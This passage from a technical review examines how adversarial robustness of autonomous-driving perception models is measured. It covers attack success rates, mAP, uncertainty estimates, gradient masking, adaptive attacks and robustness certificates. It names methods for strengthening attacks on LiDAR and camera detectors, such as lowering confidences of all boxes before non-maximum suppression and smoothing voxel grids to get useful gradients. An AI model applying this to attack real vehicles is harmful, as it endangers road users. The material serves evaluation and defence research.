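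Adding a corruption to the suite can lower a model's GAM but never raise it, so GAM values from suites of different lengths are not comparable. GAM and ReM both take the minimum of scores computed over the whole dataset, so an attacker who could choose the most damaging of three attacks for each image would usually do more harm than ReM indicates.

### Counting successful attacks

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how researchers calculate it. For attacks that hide objects, the usual formula is

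$$\text{ASR}=1-\frac{TP}{N}$$

where N is the number of labelled objects and TP the number that the detector still finds under attack. This formula attributes every missed object to the attack. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 objects on clean data and the attack hides 30 more. Half of the objects are now missing, so the ASR is 50%. If the tester leaves out the 20 that the detector had already missed, it is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

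The Wuppertal comparison of four LiDAR detectors, *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026), leaves them out for this reason. It also counts an attack as successful if the detector reports the right class with a confidence below 0.15. The table compares this rule with two others.

| Rule | The attack succeeds if | Share of what |
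|---|---|---|
| Chandorkar and colleagues | the object is missed or has the wrong class, or its confidence is below 0.15 | objects detected on clean data |
| ATLAS, removal | no predicted box reaches an IoU of 0.7 with the target | all targets in attacked scans |
| PASR | no predicted box touches at least one of the pedestrians | images with a person detected on clean data |

The two changes that Chandorkar and colleagues made affect the ASR in opposite directions. If the attack in the example above also pushes 10 of the remaining 50 objects below a confidence of 0.15, their rule gives 40 out of 80, or 50%, the same as the usual formula. On Waymo Open, their ASR never differed from the standard one by more than 0.02, which they take as support for the cut-off of 0.15. The small difference could also mean that two larger effects cancelled out.

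They also point out that the average ASR is the same at cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.15 and rises at higher cut-offs. For moving points, it is 0.702 at both and 0.742 at 0.25. They conclude that 0.15 is the best cut-off. But the values at 0.10 and 0.15 agree to three decimals for all four attacks, which suggests that the software may already have discarded every box below 0.15. In that case, a cut-off below 0.15 could not have changed the ASR.

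ATLAS defines success by overlap alone. If the detector outputs a car's box with a confidence of 0.05, the car still counts as detected under ATLAS, but the attack counts as successful under the Wuppertal rule.

Zhang and colleagues do not make clear how ATLAS treats vehicles that the detector misses even without an attack. They choose removal targets from the labels, use all of those targets as the denominator of the ASR, and describe no step that excludes vehicles the detector already misses. Yet they report an ASR of 0 for CenterPoint-4f before the attack starts. A detector with a clean mAP of about 69 surely misses some vehicles, so either ATLAS uses a filter that they do not describe or clean scans are assigned an ASR of zero by convention.

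Counting cars that a detector already missed on clean scans as successful removals would inflate its attack success rate (ASR). PTT, the detector with the highest clean mAP, had a removal ASR of 0.50 in the 60° setting. If PTT missed a fifth of the targets on clean scans and the ASR includes those misses, the attack hid only 37.5% of the cars it could have hidden. Weaker detectors would have more clean misses in their ASR, which would explain part of the paper's main result, the link between a high clean score and resistance to removal. Publishing each detector's miss rate on the same targets without an attack would show how much of the link this explains.

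### Stricter rules for pedestrians

An IoU threshold can make an attack look more dangerous than it is. If a patch shrinks a pedestrian's box to the upper 40% of the body, the IoU is 0.4, and at the common threshold of 0.5 the pedestrian counts as missed, though a car would probably still brake. The patch can also split one box into several overlapping ones that all fall below the threshold, and mAP then drops further because each of them counts as a false positive. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that both effects have inflated published results. Of the nine earlier patch attacks they list, eight rely on mAP and four on an ASR with the same kind of threshold.

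Their alternative, the *practical attack success rate* (PASR), counts a pedestrian as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the pedestrian's true box at all. It counts an image as a success if the attack hides at least one pedestrian. The first condition makes success harder, and the second makes it easier. If an attack has a 10% chance of hiding each pedestrian, independently of the others, it succeeds on 10% of images with one pedestrian and 65% of images with ten. In a dense crowd, PASR can also understate the attack's success, because a neighbour's box may overlap the true box of a pedestrian whom the detector has missed. PASR therefore depends on how crowded the dataset is, and it is most informative for images with one or two people.

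None of these rates depends on the order of the frames. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) also measures how many frames in a row an attack succeeds on. An attack that works on 15 of 30 frames has an ASR of 50%, whichever frames those are. Tracking software can fill the gaps if the attack works on every other frame, but at ten frames per second, 15 successful frames in a row last 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 22.5 metres.

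### An attack that mAP hardly registers

A score for the whole dataset can stay almost unchanged under an attack on one object per scan. In the hardest fixed-location setting of ATLAS, MSF-8f accepted 54% of the phantom vehicles, but its mAP fell only from 74.4 to 74.1. PTT accepted half of the phantoms, and its mAP stayed at 74.9. These mAP values give resilience rates of 99.6% for MSF-8f and 100% for PTT.

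A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an average scan contains 20 vehicles and, at some confidence cut-off, the detector finds 18 and reports 2 false ones, for a precision of 90%. About half of the scans contain a phantom, and MSF-8f accepts 54% of these phantoms, so the attack adds an average of 0.27 false boxes per scan and precision falls to 88.8%. If vehicle AP also falls by 1.2 points, and mAP averages Waymo's three classes, mAP falls by 0.4 points. This is close to the measured drop of 0.3, even though the example counts every accepted phantom as a false box.

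The two scores can rank attacks in opposite orders. When the simulated attacker removed points from a sector 10° wide, CenterPoint's ASR was 0.90 and its mAP was 64.3, compared with 65.7 on clean data. With a 60° sector, ASR fell to 0.77 and mAP to 60.7. The wide sector leaves more points on the target but removes points from many other objects, which affect only mAP. ASR is therefore the more useful score for studying a targeted attack, and mAP for measuring how much of the scene the car has lost.

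### Heading, distance and people outside cars

Plain mAP also ignores errors in boxes that still match. A box turned by 180° covers the same area, so its IoU stays at 1, although the planner would plan for a vehicle driving the other way. Turning a typical 4.73 by 2.08 metre vehicle box by 90° lowers its IoU to 0.28, so it no longer matches on KITTI or Waymo Open. On nuScenes, rotating a box never changes AP, which is a reason to report NDS as well in a robustness test.

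Heading accuracy fell most in the Wuppertal tests, but the pattern differed between attacks. When the attack removed points, FocalFormer3D made fairly few wrong predictions, but its remaining boxes had large heading errors. Under the feature-based attack NE, CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D lost a lot of AP, but their remaining boxes were placed more precisely. A tester who looked only at AP would have underestimated the point-removal attack. The average error on the remaining boxes can also mislead, because it may fall when an attack hides the objects that were hardest to locate. It therefore needs to be reported with the number of objects still detected.

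An overall score such as mAP also averages results across distances, so it does not show whether an attack works mainly on distant objects. At 15 metres per second, a car reaches a stationary object 20 metres away in 1.3 seconds and one 50 metres away in 3.3 seconds. The Wuppertal attacks that worked mainly on distant objects therefore leave more time to recover than the two that shift coordinates, which worked about as well on objects close to the car as on distant ones.

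Chandorkar and colleagues also grouped pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as "safety critical" because they are most at risk of dying in a crash. The table shows the percentage of its clean AP that CenterPoint lost on nuScenes.

| Attack | Cars | Pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Adding points | 3.9 | 21.9 |
| Removing points | 15.1 | 31.7 |
| NE | 16.6 | 41.9 |
| Moving points | 65.5 | 85.8 |

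Part of this gap may arise because the drops are relative and small objects usually have lower clean scores. A loss of 10 AP points is 12.5% of a clean AP of 80 but 20% of a clean AP of 50. The pattern also reverses for PointPillars, which lost 85.4% of its AP on cars and 36.5% on the more vulnerable group when lidar points were added. Still, CenterPoint would have looked almost immune to added lidar points in a test that reports only car AP, as many KITTI results do. The nuScenes mAP includes pedestrians, but only as one of ten classes.

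An attack can lower AP and confidence by very different amounts, so one loss can't be used as a measure of the other. Confidence can fall further than AP because AP uses confidence only to rank the boxes. When the attack moved points, FocalFormer3D lost 38.9% of its AP on nuScenes cars and 59.2% of its average confidence. AP can also fall further than confidence. For CenterPoint on pedestrians and two-wheelers, the same attack lowered AP by 85.8% and confidence by only 15.5%.

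### How certain the scores are

The 6,019 labelled frames in the nuScenes validation set come from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Consecutive frames show mostly the same cars on the same street, so they provide less evidence than independent frames would. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore estimates the uncertainty of its score with a *bootstrap* over scenes. It draws 150 scenes at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score from all their frames. It repeats this 2,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

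Treating frames as independent can make the confidence interval much too narrow. In an extreme case, all frames of a scene have the same score, and scores vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 15 points. Counting 6,019 independent frames then gives a 95% interval of about ±0.4 points, while counting 150 scenes gives ±2.4. Real data lie somewhere between, depending on how similar the frames of a scene are.

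Comparing clean and corrupted accuracy takes fewer scenes if both are measured on the same ones. *OccStress* (2025), a corruption benchmark for models that forecast which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied, draws the same scenes for the clean and corrupted runs in each of its 10,000 resamples. A scene that is difficult when clean is usually difficult when corrupted, so much of the variation between scenes cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In the example above, if the two scores have a correlation of 0.9 across scenes, the interval for their difference is ±1.1 points, compared with ±3.4 for two separate sets of scenes. *CGOcc* (2026) uses the same pairing to compare models. Both papers recalculate mIoU from the pooled pixel or voxel counts of each resample, because the mIoU of a set of scenes is not the average of the scenes' own mIoU values.

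The main result tables of Kong and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (ATLAS), and Chandorkar and colleagues contain no confidence intervals, but a rough one can be calculated for ATLAS. Each of its 195 drives has about 197 scans and so three attack periods, which makes about 585 different phantoms per setting. If the detector accepts each phantom either in all of its scans or in none, an attack success rate of 0.54 has a 95% interval of about ±4 points, or more if phantoms in the same drive tend to succeed together. The gap between MSF-8f (0.54) and PTT (0.50) is no larger than that, though a paired bootstrap might still show a reliable difference because both faced the same phantoms. This uncertainty is too small to explain the large gaps in ATLAS, such as that between MSF-8f (0.54) and CenterPoint (0.32).

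Resampling drives is impossible for SemanticKITTI because its 4,071 validation scans all come from a single recorded sequence. No statistical method can estimate from these scans how the results would change on another route.

A bootstrap over scenes also keeps the trained model fixed, so it does not measure how much the score would change if the same network were trained again with different random starting values and a different order of examples. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding dangerous currents in beach videos, measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately by resampling its 71 test videos and by retraining some baselines with three random seeds. When the researchers chose a new confidence threshold after each training run, the detector's score was 0.467 ± 0.040. The spread may be different on driving datasets, but many published improvements in robustness are smaller than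 0.040. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* states that its models were not retrained with several seeds, and offers the spread of four related models as a substitute.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so a benchmark of 34 models can hardly repeat it for each one. Kong and colleagues used published model weights wherever they could, which usually means one training run per model. On SemanticKITTI, five of their segmentation models have an mCE between 99.2 and 100.6. Without repeated runs, we can't attribute the order of those five to their designs.

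## How to tell whether an attack was strong enough

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, because anyone can run the altered input through the model and see the error. A failed attack proves much less. The model may be robust, or the search may have missed a perturbation that would have worked. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. A lower bound has to come from a *certificate*, a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer:

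$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true worst-case accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

Suppose an attack fools a model on 40 of 100 images, and a certificate covers 25 of the other 60. The true worst-case accuracy then lies between 25% and 60%. A better attack could lower the upper bound and a better proof could raise the lower one, without any change to the model.

### When gradients stop helping

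Gradient-based attacks work only if small changes to the input measurably change the loss. *Gradient masking* occurs when the gradient is zero or misleading even though damaging perturbations exist. Some defences and several ordinary steps in driving models cause it.

Voxelisation can weaken gradient attacks. A point's cell number jumps when the point crosses a voxel boundary, and the gradient doesn't capture the jump. This is why Zhang and colleagues could do more damage to SECOND by reversing the shifts computed from the gradient. Chandorkar and colleagues add that the encoder often filters out the noise that standard gradient attacks produce.

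Another is the removal of duplicate boxes. A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for one object, and *non-maximum suppression* (NMS) keeps the most confident one and discards the rest. Suppose a car has three boxes with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. If the attacker computes the loss from the final output, the gradient covers only the first box. Once the attack has lowered that box's confidence to 0.60, NMS keeps the second box, and the detector still finds the car.

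Confidence thresholds can also hide an attack's progress. If a detector outputs only boxes with confidence above 0.3, a perturbation that raises a phantom object's confidence from 0.05 to 0.20 leaves the output unchanged, so an attacker who can only query the model can't tell that the search is getting closer. Very confident models can also stall attacks that use gradients. If the true class has a probability p of 0.99999999, 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that class's logit is p − 1, so it becomes zero.

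### Stronger attacks and simple checks

The most important remedy is an *adaptive attack*, which the tester designs around the specific model or defence. Against NMS, the attack can lower the confidence scores of all the overlapping boxes before NMS discards any. Against voxelisation, it can compute gradients through a smooth approximation of the grid and then test the result on the real model. If a defence deletes random points, the attack can average its gradients over many random deletions.

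Testers can also combine attacks that fail for different reasons. AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020), designed for image classifiers, runs two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, a search for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and the gradient-free Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. A segmentation counterpart from 2024 runs Auto-PGD with several segmentation losses and keeps the worst result for each image. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, did the same with three other attacks on 500 photographs of pets. Taking the worst result for each image can give a lower score than the strongest single attack. If two attacks each leave 60 of 100 images correct but only 35 images survive both, the score is 60% under either attack alone and 35% under the combination.

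More steps and more random starting points help too, as long as the attack can use its whole budget. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2D detectors, used 40 to 100 steps depending on the attack, enough for each attack to reach its limit on every model. The segmentation test by Gkillas and colleagues also used 40 steps, but each step was a fortieth of the budget. An input value could therefore reach its limit only if its gradient kept the same sign in all 40 steps. If the sign was reversed in ten of them, the value got only halfway there. This may be why PGD did much less damage to LENet than Square Attack, which uses the full budget from the start. PGD lowered the mIoU to 34.7 with a budget of 0.5, while Square Attack lowered it to 19.5 with a budget of 0.3.

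Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that expose a weak attack:

- A larger budget should never do less damage, since the attacker can always make the smaller change. When Gkillas and colleagues let added points move up to 0.5 metres, SECOND kept 65.28% of its clean mAP on KITTI, but at 0.7 metres it kept 71.12%. The search at 0.7 metres must have missed attacks that were available to it.
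- An attack with full access to the model should do at least as much damage as one without. The LENet results fail this check.
- An attack should do more damage than random noise of the same size. In the stop-sign test with YOLOv8, Auto-PGD did less.

The noise control costs almost nothing, because it needs no gradients and only one run of the model per image.

### Three studies of LiDAttack

LiDAttack adds a few points beside an object and searches for the best positions by querying the detector. Chandorkar and colleagues found that it lowered AP by at most 2.6% and concluded that their detectors are robust to black-box attacks. Two other studies got very different results.

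| Study | Detector and data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | PointPillars, nuScenes cars, 10 points | attack success rate 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Chen and colleagues | PV-RCNN++, KITTI cars, 20 points | attack success rate 0.64 to 0.93 |
| Gkillas and colleagues | SECOND, KITTI, 20 points | mAP falls from 70.43 to 52.51 (25%) |
| Chandorkar and colleagues | PointPillars, nuScenes cars | AP loss 0.0% |
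| Chandorkar and colleagues | FocalFormer3D, nuScenes pedestrians and two-wheelers | AP loss 2.6% |

The ranges in the first two rows run from easy objects to hard ones.

The choice of model may explain part of the gap between SECOND and the newer detectors, but it can't explain the contrast between the first and fourth rows, which have the same detector design and dataset. The two teams used differently trained versions, with clean mAPs of 46.58 (Chen) and 35.9 (Chandorkar), but it would be odd if the weaker version were almost immune.

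The definition of success matters more. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector gives the right class with a confidence below its default threshold, or a wrong class with a confidence above it. AP can stay the same while many confidences fall, so a high success rate and a small AP loss are compatible in principle. But Chandorkar and colleagues found that average confidence on nuScenes rose slightly under LiDAttack, by 0.1% to 3.4%, for all four detectors and both groups of objects. LiDAttack searches for perturbations that lower confidence, so it probably found no effective ones. Objects that the detectors missed anyway don't explain the high success rates either. When Chen and colleagues tested adversarial training, the original detectors misidentified only 1% to 13% of objects before the attack.

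That leaves the search budget as the most likely explanation. Chen and colleagues ran 20 candidates through 1,000 generations, or about 20,000 evaluations for each object. Gkillas and colleagues allowed at most 1,000 queries, though their points could lie up to 0.5 metres from the object instead of 0.2. Using the original budget on the whole nuScenes validation set, with 20 objects in each of 6,019 frames, would take 2.4 billion runs of the detector, or nearly four years at 20 runs per second. Anyone who tests a full dataset therefore has to reduce the computation, and how they reduce it can determine the result.

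Chandorkar and colleagues describe LiDAttack's output as a "universal noise pattern", which suggests they may have reused one pattern for many objects. The original attack computes a new pattern for each object, and its success fell sharply when the object turned by more than about 10°. Most cars would be at an angle that a reused pattern did not fit. If they instead attacked only one object per scan, the other objects would have diluted the loss, and 2.6% would be a poor measure of the attack's effect on its target.

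In an indoor test, Chen and colleagues placed printed adversarial shapes, no more than 20 centimetres across, beside the target and used a flowerpot and a box as controls. The adversarial shapes caused misclassification rates of 0.75 to 0.90, compared with 0.00 to 0.15 for the ordinary objects, so the positions found by the search mattered a great deal. The Wuppertal study could have used a similar control by adding the same number of points at random. If LiDAttack did no more damage than random points, the run tested the detectors' response to clutter.

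The Wuppertal result is a valid upper bound, but it does not support the general claim about black-box attacks. A twentieth of the original search budget reduced SECOND's mAP by a quarter. Zhang and colleagues also used a black-box attack when they applied shifts computed on PointRCNN to SECOND, and they halved its score.

### The same attack on different detectors

DetecBench uses two general attacks, PGD and BIM, on the grounds that only the relative performance of detectors matters. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* also cites earlier work to argue that 20 steps are enough, especially for relative comparisons.

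The same attack program can be stronger against one detector than another. Suppose two detectors have true worst-case mAPs of 10 and 20, but the attack lowers the first only to 40 and the second to 30. The first detector then looks more robust when it is actually less so. Comparisons between detectors are reliable only if the gap between measured and true worst-case mAP is similar for each, or if the detectors differ by much more than those gaps do.

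Lébé and colleagues show both cases in their experiments. They tested a 2D detector called SSD and versions of it whose design limits how much a change in the input can change the output. The table gives the mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for two versions that were also adversarially trained, measured on everyday photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset. The attacks had an ℓ2 budget of 5.

| Attack | Ordinary SSD | Constrained SSD |
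|---|---|---|
| PGD on classification | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| PGD on box position | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| DAG (changes the classes of proposed boxes) | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| TOG, inventing objects | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| TOG, hiding objects | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| TOG, changing classes | 38.4 | 53.7 |

The ordinary SSD looks more robust than the constrained one under PGD, but less robust under the other four attacks. Both models had trained against the two PGD attacks, so a test with PGD alone would have measured robustness only to attacks used in training. The most damaging attack was DAG for the ordinary model and PGD on classification for the constrained one.

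On KITTI, without adversarial training and with a budget of 1, two constrained designs beat the ordinary SSD by more than 30 points under all six attacks. This supports DetecBench's defence for detectors whose scores are far apart. Its rankings of detectors with closer scores are less certain. PGD and BIM differ mainly in their starting point, so gradients that mislead one attack will probably mislead the other. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* acknowledges that general attacks may overlook weaknesses specific to detection, and describes plans to add dedicated attacks. Running several of these on one detector from each family would show how often the ranking changes.

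### Proving a lower bound

*Randomised smoothing* can certify large networks because it treats them as black boxes. The program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, runs the model on each, and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p > ½ under the noise, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can change it:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

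Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.2, R is 0.17 when p = 0.8 and 0.47 when p = 0.99. The program has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, which classifies by vote, and not to the original network. Yan and Yin call smoothing the accepted method for large datasets, but note that it shrinks decision regions. A class that occupies a narrow region can lose the vote because most noisy copies fall outside that region.

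A second method limits the network's sensitivity by design. A network is *L-Lipschitz* if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If the top class of a correctly labelled pixel scores M higher than the runner-up, an attacker needs an ℓ2 change of at least M/(√2·L) to flip the pixel's label. Massena and colleagues extend this to whole images by dividing the attacker's total ℓ2 budget among the pixels. For example, if four correct pixels need changes of at least 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.20 and the budget is 0.1, the squares of the changes used can add up to at most 0.1² = 0.01. The first two squares total 0.0061, and the third would bring the total to 0.0125, so the attacker can flip at most two pixels. The bound is conservative because it assumes that the attacker can produce any output change of the permitted size.

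Patch certificates rely on running the model on many copies of the image, each with a different part masked. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers all of it, so the attacker can't influence that copy. If the detector still finds the object there, and the method for merging the results keeps that detection, the patch can't hide the object. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) certified 68.0% of the objects in Pascal VOC this way, against a square patch that covers 1% of the image and lies far from the object. *DetectorGuard* (2021) guarantees only that the detector finds part of the object or that the system raises an alert, which doesn't give the car the object's location.

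### How much certificates cover

The most impressive certified results are for segmentation. On Cityscapes, Massena and colleagues certified 81.8% of pixels against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 0.1, in about a tenth of a second per image. Smoothing a separate, unconstrained network with 80 noisy copies certified 83.1% but took about a minute per image. With 60 copies and a different σ, smoothing certified only 53.5%, so a low certified score can also result from too few copies or a poorly chosen σ.

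The budget, however, is tiny. The images have 3.1 million colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, and an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 lets an attacker change only 650 of them by one brightness level out of 255. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels allows an ℓ2 norm of about 56, more than 500 times as large. Attacks at that budget already reduce the scores of almost every segmentation model in SemSegBench to near zero, so no certificate could show those models to be robust to it.

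Pixel accuracy also favours large surfaces such as roads and buildings. For the class "person", the guaranteed IoU is much lower:

| ℓ2 budget | Guaranteed IoU, "person" |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 47.37 |
| 0.01 | 31.76 |
| 0.05 | 11.43 |
| 0.1 | 3.83 |

Massena and colleagues call these figures the "worst reachable" IoU, but they are lower bounds, and a real attack might not bring IoU close to them. Certification also lowers clean performance. A constrained network trained for accuracy had a clean mIoU of 51.80, against 64.55 for an unconstrained one, and its decisions were still too fragile to certify usefully. Giving the certified network larger margins reduced its accuracy further.

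*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) presents a method that leaves far fewer pixels uncertified than smoothing does on 200 Cityscapes test images. But its guarantee assumes that perturbations are drawn uniformly from the permitted set. An attacker picks the worst one, so this is an average-case result and gives no lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

Lébé and colleagues note that certification of object detection is at an early stage. NMS, IoU matching and predicting box coordinates all make proofs difficult. Their own detector is constrained except for the part that predicts coordinates, and it has no certificate. The detection task in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses images of 52 by 52 pixels, which have about one 530th as many pixels as a nuScenes image. Its network is a version of YOLOv2, an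 old 2D detector, with a much smaller backbone. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) had the same task. A program passes if it proves that at least one sufficiently confident box still predicts the object under every permitted perturbation. Such a proof shows that no permitted perturbation can hide the object, but a perturbation could still make the network detect an object that isn't there.

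Recent patch certificates mostly concern classification. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends masking to images on which the masked copies disagree or the model is wrong to begin with. "Detection" in the title refers to detecting the attack.

For LiDAR, *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) divides a point cloud into overlapping subsets, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. The certificate is based on how many votes a perturbation of limited size can change. The method classifies single objects from the ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN datasets and does not locate cars in a street scene.

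*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a study outside driving, gives both an upper and a lower bound on robustness for the same images. It verifies networks that locate keypoints on a partly covered object. With a loose error tolerance, the network passed the tests on all 200 images, and the verifier proved it robust on 199. With the tightest tolerance, it passed on 86 of 97 images, but the verifier proved it robust on only 10. On the other 76, the network may be robust or may fail under an occlusion that the tests did not include.

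## Comparing results across datasets and threat models

Two robustness scores are comparable only if the tests match or someone can correct for the differences. The tests may differ in the perturbation, the test data, the scoring rule or the model's training data. These differences are easy to miss, partly because researchers often give different tests the same name.

### One name, several test sets

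At least three test sets share the name nuScenes-C: the LiDAR-only set of Kong and colleagues, the 27-corruption set of Dong, Kang and colleagues, and a camera-only set from the RoboBEV project. The first two teams also each published a KITTI-C. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* avoids the clash by using the names nuScenes-R and Waymo-R.

Recent papers use both of the first two versions. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) tests on the sets of Kong and colleagues, while *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) tests on the 27-corruption KITTI-C. Sometimes the scores help to identify the set. For example, *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) lists the same fog and snow scores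 for CenterPoint as the 27-corruption version of nuScenes-C.

*MambaFusion* (2026) describes nuScenes-C as 20 corruption types in four categories: weather, sensor noise, motion blur and damage to objects. The version by Dong, Kang and colleagues has 27 types and a fifth category, misalignment, so the 20 types are probably a subset of theirs. MambaFusion's mAP is 74.9 on clean data and averages 68.5 under corruption. That average is not comparable with one over all 27 types unless the extra types are excluded.

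A study that adopts a published protocol may still use different settings. Zhuo and colleagues say they adopt RoboBEV's protocol, but their "Dark" corruption multiplies pixel values by 0.85, 0.325 or 0.3, while RoboBEV uses 0.5, 0.4 or 0.3. Their "Frame Lost" replaces one camera's picture with another's, so the model receives a duplicated view instead of a gap or an old frame.

Papers also use the same name for different scores. Kong and colleagues use mCE for a model's error relative to a baseline's. According to Song and colleagues, *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* uses it for the average number of AP points lost. A detector whose AP falls from 70 to 49 could have an mCE of 93 by the first definition and 21 by the second. Similarly, Hendrycks and Dietterich's "relative corruption error" involves a baseline, but Dong, Kang and colleagues use the term for the relative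 drop from a model's own clean score.

### Averages over different lists

Song and colleagues warn that average scores on the 27-corruption sets are not directly comparable between kinds of detector. Dong, Kang and colleagues did not test LiDAR-only detectors under camera noise, which cannot affect them. Fusion detectors are tested under camera noise, but their accuracy may drop only slightly. RoboDistill, for example, loses less than 3 points of mAP under Gaussian camera noise, and mild results like this raise its average. The misalignment tests, which are used only on fusion detectors, may lower it again. A fairer comparison would use only the corruptions tested on both kinds of detector, or would use the LiDAR-only detector's clean score for every camera corruption, since its score would not change.

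Pooling data from different corruptions also gives a different result from averaging their separate AP scores. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calculates AP in one pass over a validation set that mixes six corruption types, and notes that this is not an average of six separate evaluations. Suppose a test has two corruptions, with 10 cars under each. Under the first, the detector finds all 10 cars with a confidence of 0.6 and reports no false ones, so AP is 1. Under the second, it finds all 10 with a confidence of 0.7 but also reports 10 false cars at 0.9, so AP is 0.5 on a smoothed precision-recall curve. The average of the two scores is 0.75. In a pooled evaluation, AP is 0.67 because the false cars rank above all 20 real ones.

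### The same error under two matching rules

Suppose a detector predicts a box for a car 1.9 metres wide, with the right size and heading but 0.4 metres too far to one side. The predicted and true boxes share 1.5 metres of width and together cover 2.3 metres, so their IoU is 1.5/2.3, or 0.65. Waymo Open requires 0.7, so the prediction counts as a false positive and the car as missed. nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres, and 0.4 metres is within all four of its limits, so the prediction counts as a match at every limit.

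Suppose a detector's car boxes were exact and a perturbation moved each one 0.4 m sideways, changing nothing else. Average precision (AP) on cars would fall to zero on Waymo Open, which matches boxes by overlap, but stay the same on nuScenes, which matches them by the distance between centres. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) also counts position error, but it would fall by at most 4 points. Dividing by the clean score doesn't make the results comparable. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* reports the average score under perturbation as a share of the clean score. For AP on these cars, that share would be 0 on Waymo-R and 1 on nuScenes-R, the paper's perturbed versions of the two datasets.

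Waymo Open matches a predicted box to a real car by how much the two boxes overlap, while nuScenes matches them by the distance between their centers. Shifting lidar points can distort the predicted box enough to fail the overlap rule but still pass the center-distance rule. Deleting points can make the detector miss the car entirely, which fails both. Shifting points will therefore tend to look more harmful relative to deleting them on Waymo Open than on nuScenes, and the two datasets can disagree about which perturbation is worse.

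### Do denser scans make detectors more robust?

Chandorkar and colleagues call point density and robustness "largely orthogonal" because shifting points harmed their two voxel detectors more on the denser Waymo Open scans than on the other dataset. But several other things also changed between the two datasets.

| | nuScenes | Waymo Open |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR beams, as they describe the sensors | 32 | 64 |
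| Average points per frame | 34,000 | 177,000 |
| Classes in the usual score | 10 | 3 |
| Standard matching rule | centre distance | IoU |
| PillarNeSt weights | published | trained by the Wuppertal team |
| Clean mAP of PointPillars | 35.9 | 58.4 |

The matching rule alone could produce a difference as large as the one they found. If an attack shifted every car's box sideways by 0.8 metres, the boxes would fail only the tightest of the four nuScenes limits, so AP would fall by about a quarter. On Waymo Open, every box would fail. FocalFormer3D's loss on cars was 38.9% on nuScenes and 88.5% on Waymo Open. The pillar detectors, however, lost about the same on both datasets, so the rule could explain the result only if the attack mostly displaced boxes in the voxel detectors and did something else to the pillar ones. Rescoring the existing nuScenes predictions with an IoU of 0.7 would test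 this without new attacks.

The difference in density may also be smaller than it looks. Five merged nuScenes scans, a common input, contain about 170,000 points, nearly as many as one Waymo frame. If the Wuppertal detectors used merged scans, the comparison was between inputs of similar density.

Some of the team's results suggest that density does help. The team attributes the damage from removing points on nuScenes to its sparse scans, which implies that denser scans offer some protection against this attack. The team also compared attack success with the number of points on each object within a single dataset, which keeps the matching rule and training the same. Objects with more points were harder to attack for most combinations of detector and attack, but three combinations showed no relationship and four showed the reverse. This comparison also has weaknesses, because objects with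 more points are usually closer to the car, and the team counted the points after the attack, which may have added or removed some.

The evidence supports only the claim that a denser dataset did not protect two voxel detectors against shifted points. Researchers could isolate the effect of density by deleting every second beam from Waymo Open, retraining the same detectors on the thinned scans, and repeating the attacks with the same budget and matching rule. Kong and colleagues thinned scans from one dataset for a similar reason. But their conclusion that a model's resilience depends on the sensor setup also rests partly on comparisons between datasets, which don't isolate the effect of the sensor setup.

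### Budgets without a common unit

Attack budgets limit different things, and each leaves something important open.

| Budget | Example from earlier tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change per pixel value | 8 levels out of 255 | how many pixels change |
| Shift per LiDAR point | 10 cm | how many points move |
| Number of added points | 20 or 164 | where the points go |
| Width of the attacked sector | 10° to 60° | how much of the target lies inside |
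| Patch area | 1% of the image | the colours in the patch |

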